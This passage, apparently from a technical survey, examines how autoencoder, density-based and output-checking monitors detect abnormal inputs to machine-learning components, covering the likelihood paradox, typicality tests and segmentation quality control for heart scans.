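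A plain autoencoder became better at separating the two kinds of jet early in training, then became worse. By the time its error on normal jets reached its minimum, the AUROC was close to 0.5. Reducing the code from six numbers to five, four, three or two gave similar results. Developers often stop training when the error on held-out normal data is lowest, but here that rule selected a network that was almost useless as a monitor.

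Yamaç and colleagues' tests on degraded photographs gave equally poor averages. Across 16 settings with noise, blur, rain or underwater conditions, the plain autoencoder had a mean AUROC of 0.504 and the VAE 0.452. These figures are weak evidence about monitors with narrow codes. The plain autoencoder's code held three numbers for every four in the image, so it compressed very little. The VAE came from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Yamaç and colleagues did not train it on their clean photographs.

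Autoencoders tend to miss abnormal data that are simpler than the training data, a tendency the CMS physicists call "complexity bias". The VAE's low score on blurred images, which it reconstructed better than clean ones, is an example. In a linear autoencoder, if an image fades halfway towards the average training image, the part that the network cannot reconstruct is halved, and the squared error falls to a quarter. Fog also removes contrast and detail, so a monitor's error could fall as visibility gets worse.

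### Memory modules

One proposed fix, from Gong and colleagues in 2019, limits what the decoder can receive by adding a memory of prototype codes learned from normal data. The network compares each new code with the prototypes and gives the decoder a weighted blend of the closest matches instead of the code. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the blend stays within the range of the prototypes, which prevents extrapolation in the latent space. A blend of prototypes from two groups can still fall in the gap between them, so the network has to limit how many it combines.

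According to Bouman and Heskes, a memory module can reduce unwanted reconstruction of abnormal data, but it also makes the network much worse at reconstruction in general and harder to train. Yamaç and colleagues list mixed benchmark results. With each class treated as normal in turn, the memory autoencoder had a mean AUROC of 0.952 on MNIST, compared with 0.947 for their plain autoencoder. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.585, compared with 0.690. The two networks probably differed in more than the memory module, so these figures do not isolate its effect.

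### Normalised autoencoders

A normalised autoencoder, which Yoon, Noh and Park introduced in 2021, raises the error wherever the network reconstructs well but normal data are scarce. It turns the reconstruction error *E*(*x*) into a probability density:

*p*(*x*) = exp(−*E*(*x*)) / Ω

The number Ω is the integral of exp(−*E*(*x*)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1. A low error at one point therefore leaves less probability for other points. The linear autoencoder in the diagonal example has no such density, because its error is 0 along an infinite line, which makes Ω infinite.

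Training makes the normal data as probable as possible under this density. Ω is too hard to calculate directly, but its effect on training can be estimated from samples. The resulting training loss is

loss = (average error on normal data) − (average error on points sampled from *p*)

The method draws the samples by starting from a set of points and repeatedly moving each one in the direction that lowers its reconstruction error, with some random noise added. The points collect in regions that the network reconstructs well. If a region also contains normal data, the two terms balance; otherwise, training raises the error there.

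The CMS physicists found this method hard to use. Once the error on normal jets had reached its minimum, the network could lower the loss only by increasing the error on the sampled points, and after about 275 passes through the data both errors diverged. Replacing the difference with a function that is smallest when the two averages are equal stopped the divergence. The AUROC then rose until about pass 4,000 but later fell, even though the averages stayed equal. The region of low error had spread beyond the normal data, which could not be detected from the averages because they contain no information about where the sampled points lie.

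The physicists therefore measured the Wasserstein distance between the normal data and the sampled points, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match the other. For example, points at 0 and 1 must move an average of 2 to match points at 2 and 3. The distance increased when the AUROC began to fall, so they could use it, without any abnormal examples, to tell when to stop training.

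The Wasserstein normalised autoencoder minimises the Wasserstein distance directly during training. Its training was stable, and it separated the jets best when the distance was smallest. It performed at least as well as the earlier normalised autoencoders across a range of simulated signals, and retraining from different starting weights changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. It worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it did not need a narrow code to keep it from copying its input. When trained on the dark-matter jets instead, it could also identify top-quark jets as abnormal, which suggests less complexity bias.

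The extra computation can make training take up to ten times as long as for an ordinary normalised autoencoder, but at runtime the network works like any other autoencoder. The main doubt is whether the method would work for camera images. For general data with *d* dimensions, the distance between a sample of *n* points and the distribution they came from shrinks no faster than *n*^(−1/*d*). At that rate, halving the distance takes 2^*d* times as many points. For eight features that is 256 times, but for a 784-pixel image it is far more than any dataset could provide. The CMS physicists suggest an approximation that averages distances along one-dimensional projections, but they did not test it on high-dimensional data.

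### Pushing reconstructions away from disturbed inputs

The push-and-pull method of Yamaç and colleagues raises the error at chosen points near the normal data. Let *x* be a normal input, *x̃* a disturbed version of it, and *x̂* the network's reconstruction of *x̃*. With *d*(*a*, *b*) for the distance between two points, the method adds this term to the ordinary reconstruction loss:

*d*(*x̂*, *x*) + max(0, α *d*(*x̃*, *x*) − *d*(*x̂*, *x̃*))

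The left-hand part is the pull and the right-hand part is the push. The distance the push requires grows with the size of the disturbance. If the push term is at most ε, the reconstruction error on the disturbed input is at least α *d*(*x̃*, *x*) − ε.

That guarantee covers only the disturbances sampled during training. Small disturbances of the diagonal data between (−1, −1) and (1, 1) would never reach (100, 100), so the added term would not raise the error there. The term would raise the error in a gap between two groups of normal data only if disturbed points fell inside the gap.

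Setting α to 0 removes the push and leaves a denoising autoencoder, so comparing the two shows how much the push contributes. In the tests with one class as normal, mean AUROC on MNIST was 0.947 for the plain autoencoder, 0.985 with denoising and 0.994 with the push added, so most of the gain came from denoising. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.690, 0.693 and 0.713, so the push contributed more there, but the result was still poor.

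On the degraded photographs, push and pull raised the overall AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929, and the two-stage version raised it to 0.941. The digit tests suggest that a second stage helps most when the first reconstructs some abnormal data too well. With 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 as normal, the second stage raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816, probably because the first stage had reconstructed the abnormal 1s too well. In another test, with 1 among the normal digits, the AUROC rose only from 0.921 to 0.922.

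The photograph results depend partly on how the researchers chose the test images. Eight of the 16 settings tested blur or noise, which were both among the training disturbances. The other eight tested rain and underwater conditions, which were not among them. However, the clean images for those eight settings came from a separate collection of very high-resolution photographs, so the network may have responded to differences in content or sharpness as well as to the rain or water.

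One set of 200 frames with motion blur shows how much this can matter. Yamaç and colleagues compared the same frames with two sets of clean images:

| Network | AUROC against clean versions of the same frames | AUROC against the high-resolution photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.411 | 0.162 |
| VAE | 0.057 | 0.102 |
| Push and pull | 0.947 | 0.998 |
| Push and pull, two stages | 0.985 | 1.000 |

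The choice of clean images alone changed the plain autoencoder's score by about 0.25. None of the 16 settings combined a new type of degradation with clean versions of the same images, so the ability to detect new types is less certain than it appears from the averages. Push and pull also scored only 0.608 at the lowest of five blur levels, below the plain autoencoder's 0.727.

### Searching for blind spots

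The failures vary between training runs, so Bouman and Heskes recommend checking each trained network for them. If the network's code has two numbers, developers can do this without abnormal examples by repeating the grid search from the digit experiments and looking for low reconstruction errors where few normal data are encoded.

A grid is impractical for larger codes. With 100 values per dimension, a two-number code requires 10,000 images and a nine-number code requires 10¹⁸. For larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest projected gradient descent, which adjusts a candidate step by step to lower its error and moves it back whenever it leaves an allowed region. Developers could define that region as all codes more than a certain distance from the normal ones. Bouman and Heskes did not test this version.

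A well-reconstructed abnormal image proves that the monitor has a blind spot, but a search can miss blind spots that exist. Gradient descent may stop before it reaches the lowest error. A search of decoded images also covers only points on the learned manifold, whereas a real camera frame can lie slightly off it and still have a low error. Developers should run the search on the exact version they will deploy, since one more pass of training can create or remove a blind spot. They also have to inspect the images it finds, because some, like the slanted 1, will be normal cases that the monitor should accept.

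## Scoring by probability density

Reconstruction error does not depend on where a point lies along the learned manifold, so it can be 0 for a point on the manifold but far from the normal data. A density score can detect such a point because a probability model assigns lower density where normal data are rare. The linear Gaussian model shows how the two scores are related.

### Distance along the manifold

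Suppose the normal data follow a Gaussian centred at the origin. It has variance λᵢ in each direction *v*ᵢ that principal component analysis keeps, and the same small variance σ² in every direction that it discards. Taking the logarithm of the density gives

−2 log *p*(*x*) = Σ (*x* · *v*ᵢ)²/λᵢ + ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²/σ² + constant

where the sum runs over the kept directions, *i* ≤ *d*. The sum measures how far the latent code lies from the centre of the normal codes. The next term is the squared reconstruction error divided by the noise variance. Without the constant, the total is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations instead of the original units.

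The diagonal data from the earlier examples have a variance of 4 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it:

| Point | Along the manifold | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | 0.125 | 450 | 450.125 |
| (100, 100) | 5000 | 0 | 5000 |

The total averages 2 for normal points and exceeds 13.8 for only one in a thousand of them. It therefore detects both (2, −1) and (100, 100), although each looks ordinary in one of the two parts.

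Simply adding the parts works less well in many dimensions. In the earlier example of an image with nine kept directions and 775 discarded ones, the total varies by about 40 from one normal image to the next. A code coordinate five standard deviations from its mean adds only 25, too little to stand out from that variation. The code part alone averages 9 and varies by about 4, so the same deviation is easy to detect in it. Giving each part its own threshold, or rescaling the parts before adding them, works better.

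The two terms of a VAE's training loss correspond roughly to these two parts. The negative of this loss is a lower bound on log *p*(*x*), and a monitor can use either the whole bound or just one of its terms as its score.

### A monitor for a taxiing aircraft

Byun and Rayadurgam used only the VAE's code. For a code *z* with κ coordinates, they defined the monitor's confidence that the input is in-distribution as

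conf(*z*) = (∏ exp(−*z*ᵢ²/2))^(1/κ)

Each factor is 1 when its coordinate is 0, 0.61 when the coordinate is ±1, and 0.011 when it is ±3. The exponent 1/κ turns the product into a geometric mean, so the score does not shrink just because the code has more coordinates. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

They built this score into a prototype system that taxis an aircraft autonomously. Their reason for monitoring was that even a nearly perfect model will almost always have corner cases, and often only the design of the surrounding system can deal with those. They proposed the score as a trustability signal for deciding at runtime whether to rely on a particular output. The monitor computed it in real time with moderate overhead.

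The published evidence consists of four illustrative cases: normal conditions, the end of the runway, a stretch with skid marks, and the edge of the runway. The scores roughly matched how common each kind of case was in the training data. Byun and Rayadurgam reported no detection or false-alarm rates and did not compare the scores with the taxiing model's errors. Their list of future work includes ways to assess the confidence score and evaluate its performance.

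Some of that evaluation needs only arithmetic. If the codes follow a standard Gaussian, each *z*ᵢ² averages 1. With 32 coordinates, the number in the VAE they used for test generation, a typical training point scores about exp(−½), or 0.61, and 95% of points score between 0.46 and 0.75. (Scores run somewhat higher if the monitor takes the centre of each cloud as the code, because the centres spread less than the clouds do.)

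The origin gets the top score of 1.0, but almost no data lie there. Typical codes are about 5.7 from the origin, and only about one in two billion falls within a distance of 2. If the encoder maps a featureless image close to the origin, the monitor will rate that image as more normal than nearly every training image.

The geometric mean also dilutes large deviations. Suppose one coordinate is 5, which happens less than once in a million draws from a standard Gaussian, and the other 31 are ordinary. The score is then 0.42. A threshold strict enough to catch this input would also flag about 0.5% of normal frames, because their codes score even lower.

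Finally, the formula does not include the residual, so any two inputs with the same code receive the same score. In the diagonal example, (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) share a code and both score 0.94, although (2, −1) has a squared reconstruction error 450 times the normal average.

### Mahalanobis distance between codes

A plain autoencoder's codes have no known distribution, but developers can estimate one. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training codes and measured the distance of a new code *z* as

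*D*(*z*) = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

The distance uses a covariance matrix to account for coordinates that differ in scale and coordinates that vary together. The distance and the reconstruction error were each divided by their own standard deviation on held-out normal data, then added, so that neither would dominate the combined score.

The method was a response to failures of reconstruction error on MNIST. An autoencoder trained only on the digit 0 reconstructed some other digits better than it reconstructed about half of the new 0s. Denouden and colleagues then trained autoencoders on each digit in turn, with ten code sizes. With the code size that suited reconstruction error best, adding the latent distance raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. For the digit 3 it rose from 0.861 to 0.912, but for 5 it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The average over the ten digits rose only from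 about 0.92 to 0.93.

The gain was much larger for wider codes, which reconstruct all digits better, including abnormal ones. With the digit 2 as normal and a 64-number code, the AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.937. The latent distance therefore makes the choice of code size matter less, which helps because developers cannot find the best size from normal data alone. The latent distance stopped helping at the widest codes. With 512 numbers and 0 as the normal digit, the AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.773, possibly because the covariance matrix then has over 130,000 distinct entries and the training set had only about 5,000 images of each digit.

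A single mean and covariance describe only one group of codes. In the earlier example of two equal clusters centred at −3 and 3, the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. The midpoint has a distance of 0 and the centre of each cluster has a distance of 0.95, so the score ranks the improbable midpoint as the most normal point. Denouden and colleagues left normal data with several classes to future work. A mixture of several Gaussians or the distance to the nearest training codes can account for separate groups, but a plain nearest-neighbour search compares every new case with the whole training set.

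Bouman and Heskes object to all scores of this kind because abnormal data can have the same codes as normal data. An encoder maps many inputs to one code, and in a linear autoencoder those inputs fill a flat subspace. Most of them lie far from the learned manifold, so the residual detects them. Bouman and Heskes's decoded mixture of the digits 0 and 1 was harder to detect. Its code lay close to those of some real digits, and the network reconstructed it more accurately than those digits. No threshold on the code, the residual or their sum could therefore flag the mixture without also flagging the real digits.

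### The likelihood paradox

Instead of combining two partial scores, a monitor can use a model that estimates the density of the whole input. A normalizing flow does this exactly. If its invertible function maps *x* to the code *z*, then

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det *J*|

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *z* with respect to *x*. The determinant measures how much the function stretches the space around *x*. For one-dimensional data with a standard deviation of 2, the function is *z* = *x*/2, and the determinant is ½. The density is half that of a standard Gaussian at the matching code, because the same probability covers twice the length.

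The density a trained model gives an input is called the input's likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether unfamiliar images have low likelihoods. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model gave a typical house number a density about 2^3300 times higher than that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

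A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothing. A VAE and an autoregressive model, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, had the same problem. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained flows barely changed it. The problem did not occur in reverse, as a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. The flow gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single colour.

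Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of the effect to variance. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. The same effect appears under a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, where density is higher when Σ*x*ᵢ²/2 is smaller. This sum averages 1,536 for points with variance 1 in every dimension, but only 384 for points with the same mean and a variance of 0.25. Ordinary points in the narrower set therefore have a higher density than those in the wider one. When the researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both collections rose, as predicted. Fog similarly reduces the variation in a camera frame's pixel values.

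A more accurate model does not necessarily remove the problem. Let *P* be the distribution of the normal data, *Q* that of the abnormal data, and H the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The difference in average log-likelihood between the two is

E_P[log *p*] − E_Q[log *p*] = KL(*Q* ‖ *p*) − KL(*P* ‖ *p*) + H(*Q*) − H(*P*)

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) builds on this identity, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. A perfect model has KL(*P* ‖ *p*) = 0, but the difference is still negative if the entropy of the normal data exceeds that of the abnormal data by more than KL(*Q* ‖ *p*). In one dimension, with variances of 1 for the normal data and 0.25 for the abnormal data, the entropies differ by 0.69 and KL(*Q* ‖ *p*) is 0.32, so the difference is −0.37. Javid and colleagues found a similar trade-off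 in the errors of diffusion models.

Density also depends on how the data are encoded. If brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is the same across that range. Squaring every value loses no information, but it makes the density at what was originally 0.1 nine times the density at what was originally 0.9. A low density alone therefore does not show that a case is abnormal.

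### Typicality

The origin problem in the taxiing monitor's score is an example of a more general effect. In a standard Gaussian with *d* dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √*d* from it because there is so little volume near the centre. Samples from any distribution likewise tend to come from its typical set, the points where −log *p*(*x*) is close to its average value.

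In 2019, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed flagging data whose likelihood is unusually high or low, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Their test averages −log *p*(*x*) over a batch of cases and raises an alarm if the result differs too much from the average on the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches at random from held-out normal data. Applied to the taxiing score, this approach would treat 0.61 as the ideal value and flag a score of 1.0.

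They also tested a simpler version, which measures how far the length of a flow's code is from √*d*. The table gives the share of abnormal batches that each test flagged, with Glow as the model. Both tests flagged between 1% and 3% of normal batches.

| Training images | Abnormal images | Likelihood, batches of 2 | Likelihood, batches of 10 | Code length, batches of 2 | Code length, batches of 10 |
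|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing | Letters in varied fonts | 8% | 69% | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 9% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 64% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The likelihood test was reliable for batches of ten and weak for batches of two, but a runtime monitor usually has to assess one case at a time. It could pool ten successive camera frames, which would take a third of a second at 30 frames a second, but successive frames resemble one another, and the test assumes independent cases. The code-length test, which is closest to a corrected taxiing score, missed the handwritten digits completely.

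Some failures persisted at any batch size. With a flow trained on celebrity portraits, the test could not separate CIFAR images from new portraits because their likelihoods were too close. The likelihoods of the same data overlapped less under other models, so the test's success depends on the model as well as the images.

Osada and colleagues identified another weakness of code length. Because the length is a single number, a code with atypical values can still have the typical length. Their example is the five-number code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), whose length is exactly typical. The problem is worse with 32 coordinates. A code of √32 followed by 31 zeros also has the typical length, and its taxiing score would be an ordinary 0.61, but a standard Gaussian coordinate is that large only about once in 65 million draws.

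### Likelihood ratios

Another remedy is to compare two models. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to recognise DNA sequences from bacteria that were not in the training data. The likelihood from a single model barely separated new bacteria from known ones, with an AUROC of 0.626. This likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases in a sequence, which is a poor indicator of whether the bacterium is new.

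They therefore trained a background model on copies of the same sequences with random mutations. The mutations destroy the distinctive patterns but leave the general statistics largely intact. The score is

log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*)

where *p*₀ is the background model, and a low score indicates an unfamiliar sequence. Suppose a known sequence has a log-likelihood of −1,000 for its background and −50 for its distinctive patterns, and a new one has −900 and −90. The new sequence wrongly appears more probable, at −990 compared with −1,050. If the background model gives the same values for the backgrounds and −95 for either set of patterns, the scores are 45 for the known sequence and 5 for the new one, which is the correct order.

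The method assumes that background and distinctive patterns are independent and that both models describe the background equally well. Developers must also choose the mutation rate. Ren and colleagues tuned it on abnormal data that was either simulated or of a different kind from the test data, and found that rates between 10% and 20% usually worked well. They reported that the method outperformed existing methods on bacteria and did much better than plain likelihood on images.

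The main difficulty for a driving monitor is deciding what counts as background. Ren and colleagues defined an input as abnormal if it belonged to a new class, so they could safely cancel everything else. Rain, fog and poor light change the general statistics of a frame. If both models respond to those changes in the same way, the ratio will cancel the effect of conditions that the monitor is supposed to detect.

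Other corrections estimate how simple an image is. One uses the image's size after ordinary file compression, so that a simpler image needs a higher likelihood to pass as normal.

### Local dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, asked why models never generate the simple images to which they give such high likelihoods. The probability that a model generates an image from a region is the region's density multiplied by its volume. A model therefore almost never generates images from a very dense region if the region is thin enough.

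The paper illustrates this with a model of three-dimensional data. Most of the probability forms a thin sheet, and a small share δ forms a thin thread far away from it. Both extend about σ and are about ε thick. The density is higher at the centre of the thread than at the centre of the sheet whenever ε is smaller than σδ. For example, if σ is 1, δ is 0.001 and ε is 0.0001, the thread has ten times the density of the sheet, but only one in a thousand of the points the model generates comes from the thread.

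The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the number of directions in which the data around it can vary, which is two on the sheet and one on the thread. Kamkari and colleagues accept a case as normal only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high enough. A diffusion model can estimate this dimension. The corrections it makes to slightly noisy copies of a point are perpendicular to the manifold when the copies are close to it, so the manifold's dimension is the number of input coordinates minus the number of independent directions among the corrections.

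The method works with an existing flow or diffusion model and needs no abnormal examples for training. In the researchers' tests, it matched or exceeded the best earlier methods that used the same models. It could still cause false alarms on plain but normal cases, such as an empty road under a uniform sky. Evaluating a diffusion model repeatedly would also add to the running time.

### Work since 2025

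Researchers have not settled on a remedy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that no density model, however good, would solve the problem. One experiment fitted Gaussians to a neural network's features, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the estimated covariance, step by step, with a trivial one. Detection improved at every step. The paper also reports that a diffusion model can fail catastrophically at detecting abnormal data.

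Kim and Yoon use the entropy identity to correct the ranking. They compare each image with stored features of the normal images, add more noise to less similar images, and compute the likelihood of the noisy image. Noise raises the entropy of abnormal data and lowers their likelihood. In a preliminary test that added noise only to the house numbers, a standard deviation of about 0.01 was enough to raise the AUROC from below 0.1 to nearly 1. The full method ranked normal data above abnormal data on ten pairs of image collections.

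In a further test, Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. Detection was about as good, which raises doubt about how much the density model contributes. In this test the flow was responding to the amount of noise, which depended on the similarity between features. Those features came from a network trained on a large public image collection, so the method's success is better evidence for comparing features than for scoring by density.

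Two other approaches keep more information than a single likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) calls likelihood unreliable for detecting abnormal data and instead tests whether a flow's code looks like a sample from the expected distribution. It can test a single image by treating the coordinates of the image's code as the sample. Such a test should reject a code with one large value and 31 zeros, whatever the code's length. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises ratios, typicality tests and complexity corrections for relying on one or a few numbers. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a network that computes probabilities through sums and products, and records the likelihood at every node. The method scores batches, so a monitor that must judge each frame separately could not use it directly.

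## Checking the output itself

An input monitor's score does not depend on the component's answer. To check the answer itself, developers can train a monitor on correct outputs. This works only if the outputs have enough structure for some to be implausible.

A segmentation model assigns a label to every pixel, and the resulting map of labels is its mask. In a heart scan, the labels might be "left ventricle", "right ventricle", "heart muscle" and "background". With four labels and 256 by 256 pixels, there are 4^65536 possible masks, and almost all look like coloured static. In a correct mask, the heart muscle surrounds the left ventricle, and each structure forms a compact region. Correct masks therefore lie near a low-dimensional manifold, just as images of digits do.

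A vehicle's planned trajectory has structure too, because a car cannot jump sideways or turn on the spot. A monitor could flag a path that lacks this structure. However, a path with a plausible shape may still be unsafe, for example if it leads into a parked lorry.

A class label has no such structure. A digit classifier can return only ten labels, none of them unusual on its own, so a monitor can evaluate the label "7" only together with the image that produced it.

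### Reconstructing a predicted mask

*Efficient Model Monitoring for Quality Control in Cardiac Image Segmentation* (Galati and Zuluaga, 2021) presents an output monitor for heart scans. The data came from the 2017 Automatic Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge, which provided magnetic resonance scans of 100 patients, taken when the heart was fullest and when it was most contracted, with correct masks for both moments. Galati and Zuluaga trained an autoencoder on 80% of this data and used the rest for validation. The autoencoder received only the masks and compressed each one from 65,536 pixels to 1,600 numbers.

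In operation, the monitor passes each predicted mask through the autoencoder, which should return a good mask almost unchanged. The monitor then uses the reconstruction as a pseudo ground truth, a stand-in for the correct mask, to estimate the standard measures of mask quality, which normally require a mask drawn by an expert.

One of these measures is the Dice score. For two regions *A* and *B*, it is

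Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

where the bars denote the number of pixels. The score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point in one region to the nearest point in the other. Suppose a predicted region matches the correct 10-by-10 square except for one stray pixel 40 pixels away. The Dice score is still 0.995, but the Hausdorff distance is 40. The monitor can also produce a map of every pixel where the mask and its reconstruction disagree, for a person to inspect.

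Galati and Zuluaga tested the monitor on another 50 patients, whose correct masks the contest organisers had kept private. They trained five segmentation models and obtained the masks of a sixth from the team that built it. They uploaded all the masks to the contest website to get the real scores, then compared these with the monitor's estimates. The estimated Hausdorff distances followed the real ones more closely than the estimated Dice scores did, so the researchers used the distances to rank the models.

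They ranked the models six times, once for each of the three heart structures at each of the two moments. In five of the rankings, the monitor reproduced the real order exactly, for a rank correlation of 1.0. In the sixth, the correlation was 0.9 because the monitor swapped two models whose real distances were 16.81 and 16.95 millimetres.

These rankings include only five of the six models because the researchers left out one on which the older method they used for comparison had failed. The omitted model was the most accurate in all six settings. With it included, the published distances give a perfect ranking in four settings and correlations of 0.89 and 0.83 in the other two. In one of those two, the monitor ranked the best model third.

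The estimated distances were also too small in every comparison, between 31% and 69% of the real ones, probably because the reconstruction starts from the mask under test and keeps some of its errors. This bias has little effect on how masks are ranked, but it matters when a threshold is applied. The monitor flagged a mask as suspicious if the estimated distance exceeded 50 millimetres or the estimated Dice score fell below 0.5, so a real distance would usually have to be much larger than 50 millimetres to trigger an alarm.

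A second alarm marked a mask as erroneous if its estimated Dice score and distance were both 0. Two real shapes cannot produce this result, because a distance of 0 means that they coincide and have a Dice score of 1. In the published example, the left ventricle was missing from the mask. Together, the two alarms caught 16 cases for which the contest website had returned an error instead of a score, marking 15 as erroneous and one as suspicious. The suspicious mask had an acceptable estimated Dice score of 0.814 but an estimated distance of 105 millimetres.

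These were gross failures, and a simple rule requiring every structure to be present would probably have caught many of them. Galati and Zuluaga did not report how many acceptable masks the thresholds flagged.

The monitor's speed is a clearer advantage. It took about 0.2 seconds per case, while the older method, reverse classification accuracy, took about 20 minutes. That method transfers the predicted mask to scans of other patients whose correct masks are known, assuming that a good mask will fit at least one of them well. It has to align the scans first, and the alignment often fails when disease has deformed the heart.

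The monitor was less reliable on good masks. In one example, the right ventricle had an actual Dice score of 0.89, but the monitor estimated 0.75 and marked pixels along the edges of all three structures. Galati and Zuluaga cite poor sensitivity to small errors as a limitation of current methods.

*Post-DAE* (Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues, 2020) used a denoising autoencoder to repair masks instead of scoring them. The autoencoder was trained to restore correct masks that had been deliberately damaged. On poor masks of the lungs in chest X-rays, the repair raised the mean Dice score from 0.781 to 0.865 and cut the Hausdorff distance by about two-thirds. On much better masks of the lungs and heart, it lowered the Dice score from 0.956 to 0.951. The second result suggests why small errors are hard to detect, since a reconstruction that is less accurate than the mask cannot serve as a reference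 for finding them.

### Masks that fit the wrong patient

An autoencoder that receives only masks cannot check them against the scan. If a component returned a perfect mask of another patient's heart, the reconstruction would match it and the estimated Dice score would be close to 1. Pomerleau's check on steering outputs had the same limitation.

The opposite error, a false alarm, can arise when the patient is unusual. Larrazabal and colleagues applied their autoencoder to 38 X-rays of people with tuberculosis. Radiologists had outlined only the air-filled part of the lungs, so some outlines lacked whole sections of a normal lung. The autoencoder made these outlines look more like healthy lungs. A monitor that used the result as pseudo ground truth could therefore flag an accurate outline of a diseased lung as wrong. Larrazabal and colleagues also expect the method to be of limited use for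 tumours and brain lesions, which have no regular shape.

A monitor can address both problems by using the scan when it generates the pseudo ground truth. Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs*, built such a monitor, called nnQC. Given a scan *I* and a predicted mask *S*, it generates a reference mask *G* for which

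*M*(*S*, *G*) ≈ *M*(*S*, correct mask)

where *M* is any measure of quality, such as the Dice score.

The first part of nnQC is a VAE that learns short codes for correct masks. The second is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a code in 20 steps. Three inputs guide these steps: a small copy of the predicted mask, a summary of the scan from an image encoder that other researchers had trained on medical images, and the position of the slice within the scan, as a number from 0 to 1. The position is useful because, for example, the left ventricle should look larger near the base of the heart. Finally, the VAE's decoder turns the code into the reference mask.

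Marcianò and colleagues trained the diffusion model to restore correct masks that they had damaged by shrinking them, enlarging them, cutting holes in them or adding stray blobs. The full evaluation covered seven organs and 15 datasets of magnetic resonance, computed tomography and ultrasound scans. The main benchmark used 12 of these datasets to compare nnQC with three earlier methods.

Galati and Zuluaga's autoencoder was one of the three methods. Another, by Liu and colleagues, learns the shapes of correct masks with a VAE and uses a second network to predict the Dice score. The third, by Wang and colleagues, trains a VAE on stacked scans and masks, then searches its latent space for a plausible scan-mask pair close to the one being tested. The Hausdorff distance in this benchmark excludes the largest 5% of distances.

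| Method | Uses the scan | Correlation with real Dice score | Correlation with real Hausdorff distance | Mean error in Dice score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on masks | No | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.012 |
| VAE on masks, with Dice predictor | No | 0.62 | – | 0.25 | 0.226 |
| VAE on scans and masks | Yes | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| nnQC | Yes | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.404 |

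The two methods that use the scan did best, but the autoencoder's correlation of 0.21 is surprisingly low after its success in ranking the contest models. The researchers made this benchmark's masks by damaging correct ones, some so badly that their Dice score was between 0.05 and 0.10. In one example, the autoencoder returned a blank mask when given a poor one. Any mask compared with a blank reference gets a Dice score of 0, however good or bad it is. A score of 0 may be enough to raise an alarm, but it cannot show how serious the error is.

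The benchmark also favoured nnQC, because the same procedure produced the damage in the test data and in nnQC's training data. Its lead might be smaller on errors that real segmentation models make.

Marcianò and colleagues tested real models on three heart datasets. They used nnQC and the method of Wang and colleagues to rank three segmentation networks, a set of correct masks and a weak older method. The average rank agreement (Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.87 for nnQC and 0.80 for Wang's method. Both monitors always put the correct masks first and the weak method last. Among the three networks, nnQC ordered seven of the nine pairs correctly and Wang's method ordered six. In the two pairs that nnQC reversed, the networks' real Dice scores did not differ significantly. These results are much weaker evidence of an advantage for nnQC than the results on damaged masks.

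The researchers also removed the scan and the slice position in turn, to find out how much each contributes:

| Information used besides the mask | Heart ultrasound: correlation | Heart ultrasound: mean error | Liver scans: correlation | Liver scans: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Scan | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Slice position | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
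| Both | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

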